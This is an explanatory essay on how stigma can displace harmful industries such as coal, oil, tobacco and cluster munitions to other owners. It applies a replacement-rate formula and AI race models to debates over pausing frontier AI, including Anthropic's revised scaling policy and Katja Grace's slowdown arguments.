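# When a stigmatized industry moves: oil, coal, tobacco and what they suggest about frontier AI

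## How stigma can move an industry instead of shrinking it

Stigma is social disapproval strong enough that a company loses investors, staff, customers or political support, whether or not the law changes. Displacement is the movement of a harmful activity to other owners, producers, markets or countries after pressure on those who carried it out. Displacement often follows stigma, because a campaign can make an oil field or a cigarette brand awkward for one company to own while leaving it profitable for another. Campaigners and investors have met this problem in oil, coal, tobacco and weapons. It could also arise in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) if disapproval led the more careful developers to slow down or leave and others took over the work.

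### What stigma does to a firm

*A General Theory of Organizational Stigma* (Devers, Dewett and colleagues) defines stigma more narrowly, as a label that leads a particular group of stakeholders to see an organization as having a deep-seated flaw that discredits it and strips it of its individuality. A firm can improve its own reputation by behaving better than its competitors, but a stigma attaches to the whole category. An oil company with few leaks is still an oil company, so selling the stigmatized business may be the quickest way to shed the label. The label also holds only within the group that shares it, so the business can move to an owner outside that group. A private buyer may be glad to have a coal mine that a pension fund refuses to own.

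Stigma can do companies serious practical harm. In *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (2013), Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury describe suppliers, recruits and customers who keep away, politicians who prefer to deal with "clean" firms, and partners who cancel contracts or mergers. Almost every campaign they reviewed also won restrictive legislation. Even so, they expected stigma to slow fossil fuel companies down without threatening their survival.

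Disapproval can affect behavior even where no law requires a change. Cluster munitions are shells and bombs that scatter many small explosives. The United States never joined the 2008 treaty that bans them, yet its forces have not used them since 2009. *US: Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) mentions that restraint alongside the "powerful stigma" against the weapons, but Human Rights Watch campaigns for the ban and does not test whether the two are linked. The restraint was also limited, since the Biden administration gave Ukraine cluster munitions to fire.

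### Four routes

An activity can move because its owner sells the asset, a rival makes what the withdrawing firm used to make, the same firm sells more in other countries, or the firm or its work moves to another jurisdiction. A single campaign can cause several of these shifts at once.

In August 2020 the Australian mining company BHP gave itself two years to dispose of several coal businesses. It sold its share of the Cerrejón mine in Colombia to Glencore, already a partner in the venture, and its 80% of BHP Mitsui Coal to the Australian miner Stanmore, according to Argus Media's *BHP rethinks Australia coal plans on strong prices*. The sales took the coal off BHP's books but left it for the new owners to mine.

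An Israeli artillery shell shows how a rival can pick up a product that another firm has dropped. The arms maker IMI developed the shell, a cluster munition called the M999, before Elbit Systems bought the company in November 2018. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* reports that an Elbit executive confirmed by email in October 2020 that the firm had stopped making and selling it. Investors in countries that had signed the treaty banning cluster munitions had objected to the weapon. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026), Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company set up in 2018, then took on the shell, and in September 2025 the US Department of Defense signed a $210 million contract with Tomer for a renamed version. Elbit may still be involved, because a 2024 US Army document lists it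 as a production partner, and neither Elbit nor the Army answered The Intercept's questions about that. It is better established that Israel is producing cluster munitions again. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of the Cluster Munition Monitor, an annual survey by opponents of the weapons, found evidence of renewed production.

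Cigarette makers could look for smokers in other countries without selling a factory or yielding to a rival. Between 2005 and 2010, the volume of cigarette sales fell by 12% in Western Europe and 20% in North America and rose by 17% in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *A cross-country comparison of the prevalence of exposure to tobacco advertisements*. These figures cover whole markets, so they do not show what drove any one company. *Tobacco industry globalization and global health governance* recounts that the big cigarette firms had been expanding into Latin America since the 1960s and into the newly industrializing economies of Asia in the 1980s. Growing markets may therefore have motivated them as much as disapproval at home did.

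The example of relocation is the laboratory of Nikos Logothetis, a neuroscientist who worked on monkeys at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen. In 2014 a German animal-rights group planted a caretaker there who filmed in secret for six months, and German television showed some of the footage. About 800 people gathered outside the laboratory, and Logothetis and his family received death threats. He was also charged under animal-welfare law but not convicted. In 2020 he announced that he would move his laboratory to China, where he began building a new facility in Shanghai, according to The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging*. Several colleagues were to go with him, according to *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020) from Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research and had supported him.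 But his departure explains little of the wider growth of monkey research in China and Japan, which happened mostly because both countries had built up their own programs.

### Selling an asset and closing it

"Divestment" can mean two things. When a university sells its shares in a coal company, another investor buys them and the company goes on mining. Ansar and colleagues expected such holdings to pass quickly to investors with no moral objection. When a coal company sells a mine, a new operator decides how fast to dig, how much to spend on safety and what to disclose. Neither sale takes coal off the market. Closing the mine does, at least at that site, and the owner gives up the income and pays for the cleanup.

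A company that buys a working mine or oil field normally expects to keep it producing, so most or all of the activity survives a sale. Environmental Defense Fund's *Transferred Emissions* makes the same point about oil and gas deals, which do not cut global emissions and can raise them when assets pass to less careful companies. After a closure, how much production moves elsewhere depends on whether other producers have spare capacity and whether customers will pay enough to bring it into use.

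BHP could not sell Mount Arthur, a New South Wales mine that produced about 20 million tonnes of coal a year, because no bidder would take on a cleanup bill of about US$700 million, according to The West Australian's *Big clean-up bill scared buyers away from BHP’s Mt Arthur coal mine*. The company decided to keep the mine and stop work there in 2030. The existing permit ran only to 2026, so BHP sought approval for the extra years, as its *Divestment Review* explains. Argus Media attributed the decision to strong coal prices. Campaigners quoted in The New Daily's *BHP plans to shut Mount Arthur mine* (2022) still preferred closure to a sale, although one group, the Lock the Gate Alliance, wanted it in 2026. Compared with a sale, closure reduces coal output only from 2030, and only if a buyer would have kept mining after that.

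### Counting the net change in harm

Two numbers decide whether a withdrawal reduces harm. The replacement rate is the share of the withdrawn activity that others take up, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Relative harm is the harm per unit of activity under the replacement, divided by the harm per unit under the actor that withdrew. Together they give the net effect:

change in harm = withdrawn harm × (replacement rate × relative harm − 1)

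The formula subtracts 1 for the harm that ends when the original actor leaves. The product of the two numbers is the harm that resumes under someone else, so a negative result means that harm falls.

Suppose a company withdraws from activity that was causing 100 units of harm, and others take up 70% of it, a replacement rate of 0.7. If the newcomers do 1.2 times as much harm per unit of activity, they cause 84 units of harm, and the total falls by 16. If they do 1.6 times as much, they cause 112 units, and the total rises by 12. Total harm stays the same when the replacement rate multiplied by the relative harm equals 1, so at a replacement rate of 0.7 the break-even relative harm is about 1.43.

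| Replacement rate | Break-even relative harm | Net change per 100 units, relative harm 1.2 | Net change per 100 units, relative harm 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | +20 | +60 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | −16 | +12 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −40 | −20 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | −76 | −68 |

If others take over all of the activity a company gives up, total harm rises whenever they do more harm per unit than the company did. If they take over only a fifth of it, they would have to be five times as harmful to cancel the gain. The asset may also pass to a more careful owner, and then harm falls even if all of the activity continues.

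Relative harm is often hard to measure, because the people who know most about an activity have reasons to understate the harm it does. The maker of an earlier Israeli cluster munition, the M85, claimed that fewer than 0.1% became hazardous duds. According to The Intercept, researchers with Norwegian People's Aid who studied strikes in Lebanon in 2006 found that about 10% had failed to explode. The two measures may not match exactly, but the maker's figure was too low by roughly a factor of 100.

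The formula covers only the replacement of one actor by another. If a campaign also helps to pass a tax or a ban, that effect must be counted separately. The same is true of any extra output from a buyer who digs faster than the seller would have, because the replacement rate cannot exceed 1. A rival may also need years to open a new mine, so the replacement rate can be much lower in the first year than a decade later.

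### The companies involved

Oil majors, the large shareholder-owned international oil companies such as Shell, BP and ExxonMobil, depend on public stock markets, which gives campaigners a way to reach them. A national oil company (NOC) is wholly or mainly state-owned, and its managers answer first to a government. Ansar and colleagues compare Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, with ExxonMobil in June 2013. Rosneft was pumping slightly more oil, but investors valued it at $88 billion and ExxonMobil at $407 billion. Ansar and colleagues attribute Rosneft's low valuation to the stigma of weak corporate governance. Whatever the cause, the low valuation evidently did not stop Rosneft from producing a lot of oil.

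Private equity funds are another kind of buyer. They buy companies or assets that do not trade on a stock exchange, usually to resell them, so those assets have no public shareholders for a campaign to address. In tobacco, the main actors are transnational cigarette makers such as Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco. Four of them and China's state-run company controlled 85% of the world market in 2014, according to *Trends in cigarette demand and supply in Africa*.

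Frontier AI comes from a small group of companies that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They train and run their AI systems with a great deal of compute, the processing power supplied by specialized chips in data centers. An oil company that steps back can sell its oil fields. If an AI company stepped back, its staff, customers, trained models and compute could all pass to others, though not necessarily to the same ones.

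### When a firm would have left anyway

A firm's exit from a business does not by itself show that stigma caused it, because firms also leave when they are in debt, prices have fallen, a plant is old or a government has nationalized the business. The Mount Arthur coal mine had made operating losses in two successive financial years before BHP announced its closure, The New Daily reported, so BHP would have had reason to get rid of it even if nobody had objected to coal.

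A company and its critics may also explain the same exit differently. The US manufacturer Textron stopped making the CBU-105 cluster bomb, citing a drop in orders and a political environment that made sales approvals hard to obtain, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*. Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* described the decision as a sign of growing stigma and said pressure from the financial sector had probably helped. Both explanations could be true. The US government had blocked a transfer of the weapons to Saudi Arabia in May 2016 out of concern about their use near civilians, and when disapproval leads a government to block a sale, the company loses revenue. Similarly, debt and weak prices do not always rule out stigma as a cause, since stigma can make loans more expensive or customers scarcer.

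*Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries* (Durand and Vergne, 2015) found that media attacks made arms companies more likely to sell off arms businesses. Attacks on the company itself had the largest effect, followed by attacks on others in the same line of weapons, then attacks on more distant arms firms. This pattern fits a stigma that spreads through a category, and would be hard to explain by a company's own financial troubles.

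*Sustainability or Greenwashing*, by Duchin, Gao and Xu, provides a sharper test by comparing sales of polluting plants with sales of clean ones. After a publicly known environmental incident, a firm's likelihood of selling a polluting plant rose by 1.3 percentage points, or 92% of the average rate. Sales of non-polluting plants did not respond. Firms that were only short of cash would probably have sold both kinds. The test still does not isolate the effect of public disapproval, because the incidents include fines as well as criticism, and a firm may sell to escape the regulator rather than the public.

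This uncertainty affects the arithmetic, because withdrawn harm should count only activity that would have continued without the stigma. If 40 of the 100 units in the earlier example came from a worn-out plant that was about to shut, the calculation starts from 60. At a replacement rate of 0.7 and a relative harm of 1.6, stigma then accounts for a rise of 7.2 units instead of 12. At a relative harm of 1.2, it accounts for a fall of 9.6 units instead of 16.

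## The view that a less careful actor will fill the gap

Many executives, and some people who worry a great deal about their own industry's harms, think withdrawal tends to backfire. They expect the replacement rate in the formula above to be near 1 and the relative harm to be above 1, so a campaign that drives out a careful company would leave the world worse off.

The view rests on four premises: customers will still want the product, someone else can supply it, the new supplier will be less careful, and the company that leaves will lose influence over partners, rivals and lawmakers that it was using to limit the harm. If only the first two are true, leaving achieves nothing but does no damage. It does damage only if the third or fourth is also true, and people who use the argument often establish the first two and assume the damage.

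### Petrol stations and cigarette brands

In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its carbon emissions steeply. Ben van Beurden, then Shell's chief executive, replied that if the company stopped selling petrol and diesel, drivers would fill up at other service stations and the world would gain nothing. Philip Morris International has similarly said that if it stopped selling cigarettes, smokers would buy a competitor's brand or turn to the black market. Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, applied the argument to ownership in his 2022 letter to chief executives, writing that moving carbon-intensive assets from public to private markets would not get the world to net zero.

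All three had a commercial reason to think so. But the Environmental Defense Fund, which does not sell oil, also warns that emissions can rise when fields pass to less careful companies.

The Shell and Philip Morris statements are claims that leaving would be futile. A smoker who changes brands inhales about as much smoke as before, so relative harm is close to 1 and the company's exit would leave total harm about the same. To show that its exit would increase harm, Philip Morris would also need to claim, for instance, that its competitors advertise more aggressively to teenagers. Such a claim is easier to make about an oil field, because operators differ in how much gas they burn off or leak.

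### The argument reaches AI

The argument became prominent in the AI debate in 2023, when campaigners called for a halt to the training of more powerful models. Opponents predicted that a pause confined to Western countries would push work into illegal laboratories that rented computing power abroad. They expected the researchers who cared least about safety to take remote jobs with companies in countries that had not paused, and the governments of those countries to take the chance to court AI investment. No government imposed such a pause, so these predictions remain untested. Opponents also feared that safety researchers would have nothing stronger to study than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. That concern is now out of date, because companies have since released much stronger models.

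Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a different mechanism in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He would have liked a legally enforced global pause, but he worried about regulation with so many loopholes that it worked as an "honor system". The people most concerned about the risks would obey and drop out of AI development, while "people less concerned about risks race ahead". This could happen without any developer moving abroad, because the rule would in effect bind only those concerned enough to obey it. Stigma could have the same effect, since disapproval most influences people who already partly agree with it.

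Karnofsky did not think the risk of displacement settled the question. He thought a US moratorium on training runs beyond the state of the art would probably do good even before other countries showed any sign of joining, because it would signal how serious the threat was. He expected harm from a loosely enforced executive order that was likely to lapse when the other party took power. He held both opinions with low confidence. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through the marriage, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. One commenter asked how far that explained his focus on voluntary company policies rather than an immediate pause.

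In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes displacement in a long list of ways a pause could go wrong. He writes that AI work might go underground or "shift towards less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". An exemption for national security could also move the work from civilian companies to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Supporters of a pause reply that these scenarios describe a failed pause and count against weak enforcement more than against pausing.

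### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Under the voluntary policies that Karnofsky favored, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place before its models pass certain levels of capability. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026.

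Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states the reason using all four premises. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others kept training and releasing models without strong ones, the company argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

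Fear of being overtaken was one of several reasons for the change. Anthropic (2026) also said that tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build some of the old policy's safeguards alone. As an example, it cited the research organization RAND, which judged its own highest standard for protecting a model against theft "currently not possible". A company that cannot build a required safeguard faces an indefinite pause, which gives rivals much longer to catch up.

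Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if every competitor near its level has strong safeguards and Anthropic's fall short. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the case the replacement argument describes. Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks fit, as it made explicit in an April 2026 revision, but the policy does not require it to do so in that case.

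In June 2026 Anthropic put the same reasoning to other developers and to governments. In *When AI builds itself*, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, argued that AI systems might soon design their own successors and that the world should have the option of slowing down. They warned that a slowdown without global coordination could let the "least cautious" catch up (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so they wanted a way for laboratories to verify that their rivals had stopped. Anthropic would slow down or pause only if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*.

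Critics found this convenient. In Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of warning about the end of humanity while racing ahead. In the same article, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, says the company wants people to discuss an option it does not plan to take, with its expected stock market flotation in mind. Anthropic had reportedly filed for the flotation only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The timing is consistent with Marcus's suspicion but does not prove it.

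*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of the policy, is better evidence that commercial interest played a part. It was published the day the new policy was released. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have triggered a pause or slowdown and could have badly damaged the company. The employee admitted feeling "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". The employee denied that Anthropic made unreasonable calls and saw the pressure as a reason to change the rules, since staff can assess risk more honestly when an unwelcome answer does not halt the business.

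The employee concedes that the old policy made it easy to think Anthropic had promised to pause unilaterally, and holds the company responsible for that. But by the same account, Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The 2023 proposal behind such policies, from the AI evaluation group METR, already suggested an escape clause in case cautious developers slow down and incautious ones do not. A commenter in a discussion of the post objects that the policy's wording did present the pledge as unconditional, which would make this a large change.

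An argument can serve a company's interests and still be sound, so none of this settles whether rivals would race ahead. It does affect who should judge that, because Anthropic decides for itself whether a careless rival is close enough to release it from its promises, and it can earn more if it decides that one is.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI does not work safely, the result is a disaster for everyone.

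A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins as long as the victory is safe.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety level below s − d, so winning is worth less than s − d to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s, because the leader succeeds with probability s. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

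(1 − e) × s ≥ s − d, which rearranges to s ≤ d / e.

The leader takes as many precautions as this allows. At an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead.

In a hypothetical race between three teams, A, B and C have capabilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. A leads by 0.4, so at an enmity of 1 its safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The table gives the risk after each possible departure.

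| Who leaves | Winner | Winner's lead | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| A | B | 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| B | A | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| C | A | 0.4 | 60% | 20% |

When A leaves, B and C are almost level, and neither can be very cautious without falling behind. Anthropic fears this outcome, but it depends on the gap between the remaining teams. If C's capability were 0.1 instead of 0.5, B would lead by 0.5, and A's departure would cut the risk at an enmity of 1 from 60% to 50%. The leader's exit raises the risk only if the runner-up's margin over the third team is smaller than the leader's margin over the runner-up. If the runner-up leaves instead, the leader's margin widens and the race becomes safer.

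In another version of the model, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is 1 divided by the number of teams. The risk is 80% with five teams and 75% with four. Each team that leaves lowers the risk, which is why Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman regard extra teams as a danger.

None of these teams is careless by nature. B takes fewer precautions than A because it has a smaller lead, and in A's position it would behave exactly as A does. Adding a less careful actor means going beyond the paper and fixing C's safety level at 0 whatever the others do. At an enmity of 0.5 and with all three teams racing, A must then keep its speed above C's 0.5, which limits its own safety level to 0.5. The risk rises from 20% to 50%, although C never wins. If A now leaves, B's safety level can be no higher than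 0.1 and the risk reaches 90%. One reckless competitor makes every team ahead of it less safe, and the exit of a strong leader then does the most damage.

Real people may not calculate like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind that built up a risk to themselves. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind contributed to the unsafe choices, along with appetite for risk. If that holds for AI companies, a leader's exit might ease the pressure on the firms that had been chasing it or start a closer race for first place. The experiment does not show which, because it had only two players at a time and did not test what happens when one withdraws.

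In the model, the teams' hostility and their decision to race are also fixed, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities). Partly for this reason, the paper rejects the common claim that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. On this account, a careful company has influence by staying in the industry, but some of that influence is harmful because the company's progress gives rivals a reason to hurry.

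### Why AI risk does not add up like tonnes of carbon

The replacement formula suits harms like carbon emissions, where a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever company emits it, and halving the tonnes roughly halves the damage they add. The risk of an AI catastrophe is different, because a single failure could cause one.

Suppose three careful developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and one careless developer has a 30% chance, all independent of one another. The chance that at least one of them causes it is

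1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.70 ≈ 34%.

If nothing else changes, the total risk falls only to about 33% when a careful developer leaves, but to about 6% when the careless one does. Market share matters little here, because the careless developer could have few customers and still account for most of the risk.

The direct benefit of a careful developer's exit is therefore small, and a slight change in others' behavior can cancel it. In this example, total risk rises if the exit pushes the careless developer's own risk from 30% to anything above about 31.4%. The argument here depends heavily on the premise about lost influence, which is often an afterthought in arguments about oil. If careful companies share safety methods or help to pass good laws, their departure could easily add more risk than it removes. But if they mainly make their rivals hurry, leaving could reduce risk by far more than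 one percentage point.

A related worry, called the "unilateralist's curse," is that when many actors can each take a step alone, the least cautious may decide the outcome for all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to AI and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey shows that many people want to build such systems, though far fewer may have the money and compute to do it.

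All this depends on the harm spreading beyond the developer who causes it. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a different race, in which developers who skip safety procedures move faster and save money but bear the risk themselves. A careful company could leave that race with less guilt. The four premises are most alarming when an accident at one laboratory endangers everyone.

The length of the delay also matters. Suppose a leading developer stops and a rival builds an equivalent system six months later. The replacement rate is 1, but safety researchers have gained six months. If their work lowers the risk of any new system by four percentage points a year, the delay lowers it by two points. The developer's exit then reduces the danger only if the rival's carelessness adds less than two points.

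Delay can also do harm. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average, or about 1,400 if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives safely and medicine stops aging. On those figures, roughly one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. If the chance of a safe outcome is 80%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if research would raise that chance by about two percentage points. He concludes that delays of more than a few years are rarely worthwhile, though counting the interests of future generations could justify waiting far longer. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

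In his paper, Bostrom finds one kind of slowdown relatively attractive, in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions while staying in front. Team A does the same in the race model. Such a pause leaves no gap for a less careful actor to fill, but it ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months.

He also fears that a mass movement might make the very idea of superintelligence disreputable and turn a temporary halt into a permanent one, so that the benefits never arrive. This fear and the fear of displacement cannot both come true at once, because disapproval strong enough to stop the technology everywhere would leave no less careful actor to take it up.

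## The view that stigma reduces harm even when part of it moves

People who defend stigma usually concede that some of an activity will move when respectable companies drop it, but they doubt that all of it will, because replacing those companies takes money and time. They also expect disapproval to make laws easier to pass and to spread to the places where the industry might go. Many think "someone else would do it" is a poor excuse even when it is true.

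### Selling shares that others will buy

In 2012 the climate group 350.org began asking institutions to sell their shares and bonds in fossil fuel companies within five years. Ansar and colleagues doubited that this would starve the companies of money. University endowments and public pension funds managed about $12 trillion, of which at most 2% to 5% could come out of oil and gas shares, and few funds were likely to go that far. In three decades of campaigning against tobacco, only about 80 of more than 1,000 likely candidates had sold substantial holdings. Ansar and colleagues also warned that whoever bought the shares might put less pressure on the companies to clean up.

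They thought stigma was the far greater threat, because it can change what even indifferent investors expect. Suppose an oil project will be worth $10 billion if no carbon tax passes and $4 billion if one does. If a campaign raises the chance of a tax from 10% to 40%, the project's expected value falls from $9.4 billion to $7.6 billion. A buyer with no interest in the climate faces the same loss, so selling the project does not restore its value. The campaign has this effect only where the tax would apply, so a project in another country could escape it.

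Earlier divestment campaigns grew in stages, from churches and health organizations to universities and cities, and then to large investors around the world. Protestant and Catholic churches pledged in 1980 to withdraw $250 million from banks with ties to South Africa, and in 1986 the United States passed its Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act. Harvard announced in 1990 that it had sold nearly $58 million of tobacco investments, and later that decade Massachusetts passed a law requiring complete divestment from tobacco. This order of events fits the idea that stigma makes laws easier to pass, but it is weak evidence that stigma caused these laws, since anger at apartheid or at cigarette makers could have led to both the sales and the laws.

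Campaigners adopted the theory. When the president of Brown University declined to divest because the university's holdings were too small to matter, Platform London replied in *Divestment and ending arts sponsorship both tools of oil company stigmatisation* that critics who looked only at the money were missing the stigma. Platform London relied on Ansar and colleagues for this argument, so its agreement is not independent evidence.

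Ansar and colleagues expected bank loans to be easier to block than share purchases because fewer institutions provide loans. They also expected a bank's withdrawal to matter most in countries with small financial systems, where borrowers have few alternatives. Some of those countries might otherwise take in a displaced industry, so the replacement rate falls if their banks come to share the disapproval. China's 2021 pledge to stop building coal plants abroad may be an example of a replacement financier also withdrawing.

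### Caution without a treaty

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) applies similar reasoning to AI. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thought people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down with little consideration. One of the many methods she suggested was to "agitate for stigmatization of risky actions". She expected broad condemnation to affect which jobs people take, what laboratories allow and what governments forbid.

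She responds to the fear of displacement by arguing that countries with quite different cultures have often been cautious about the same technologies. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or genetic modification of people, she notes, although these might give a country a competitive advantage. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. People can coordinate like this without a treaty because they avoid what their peers condemn and sometimes fear being blamed for not condemning it themselves.

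The comparison with AI is imperfect. Gene editing of babies had few customers and no large industry behind it when scientists and governments turned against it, whereas AI companies already have customers and investors. Nikos Logothetis's move from Germany to China to continue his monkey research suggests that countries also disagree about some practices. Grace presents her list as guesses and acknowledges that some of the weapons on it may not be useful.

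She also questions whether AI development is an arms race. In her simplest model, two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. If a disaster follows, a player who built loses 11 units in total, and a player who didn't loses 10. The table gives one player's average result for three levels of risk.

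| Player | Rival | No risk of disaster | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Builds | Holds back | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Holds back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, each player does best to build if there is no risk of disaster and to hold back if disaster is certain. With these payoffs, when the risk is between 45% and 90%, each does best by copying the other, so both will hold back if each trusts the other to. Shared disapproval could create that trust.

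Most AI researchers put the danger much lower. Grace cites a survey in which the median respondent saw a 5% to 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity, and at that risk, building is the better choice in the model. But the model assumes extinction is no worse than losing the race. If each player loses 100 units in a disaster instead of 10, building alone is no longer worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 8%. The case for mutual restraint therefore depends on how much worse than losing the players think extinction would be, and on whether they roughly agree about the risk, because a rival who thinks it is 1% will still want to build.

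In a second model, Grace gives the player a rival who puts all its effort into speed. AI that nobody has made safe carries a 7% chance of doom, and half of the player's safety work also protects the rival's system. Committing fully to safety cuts the player's chance of winning from 50% to zero, but with Grace's other assumptions it is still the best choice because it makes the rival's AI safer. This counters the claim that a careful company must stay in front to have any influence, but only if rivals use the safety work. Grace also warns that small adjustments to the numbers change the results.

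Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist, who wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replies that a delay of even a year or two would be valuable, since relations between governments change and public opinion can move quickly. She adds that technologies people dislike often fall behind by much more than that.

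Yudkowsky's own solution is an international ban on building superintelligence, which he and Nate Soares call for in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) asks for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Under either plan, stigma in one country helps mainly by making its government want an agreement, and it may do little good if no agreement is reached.

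### George and the bandits

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

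The facts the excuse depends on are all true in the story, since George's replacement is ready and would do more harm. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought that was the wrong answer. He argued that under utilitarianism George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself, and must set aside the convictions he has built his life around whenever someone else's plans make that useful.

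Williams did not think refusal was always right. In a companion story, a traveler named Jim meets a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one, and Williams thought Jim probably should. When the victims are present and the rescue is certain, a person may have to act against their own convictions.

George's case helps a company less than it might seem to, because Williams stipulates that the replacement exists and is worse, whereas a company has to show it. The excuse also assumes that George will work more slowly than the zealot, since his scruples save nobody if he is just as productive. An AI company that stays in the industry on the grounds that it is more careful than its rivals likewise has to show that its presence makes the outcome safer. Grace suspects that people overrate the benefit of having someone who shares their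 values in the job. She argues that if an advanced AI ends up pursuing aims of its own, the feelings of the people who switched it on will matter little.

The argument for refusing is also weaker when applied to a company. George would betray his own convictions by taking the job, but it is less clear that a corporation has any to betray. Williams's point is therefore a better defense of an engineer who turns down a job than of a board that sells a mine.

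Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) attacks a different version of the excuse. A hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one bowl of beans. The following week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one. Every bandit can now claim to have harmed no one, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a share of the harm, even when the share is too small to notice, so each is responsible for the equivalent of one stolen lunch.

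This defeats the excuse that a contribution is too small to matter, because a coal mine responsible for a thousandth of the world's emissions is responsible for a thousandth of the damage. The excuse that somebody else would step in can still hold, because if a new bandit replaces each one who stays at home, the villagers lose the same number of beans. Glover, who gave great weight to consequences, accepted that it sometimes does, though he thought people underrate side effects such as the example a refusal sets.

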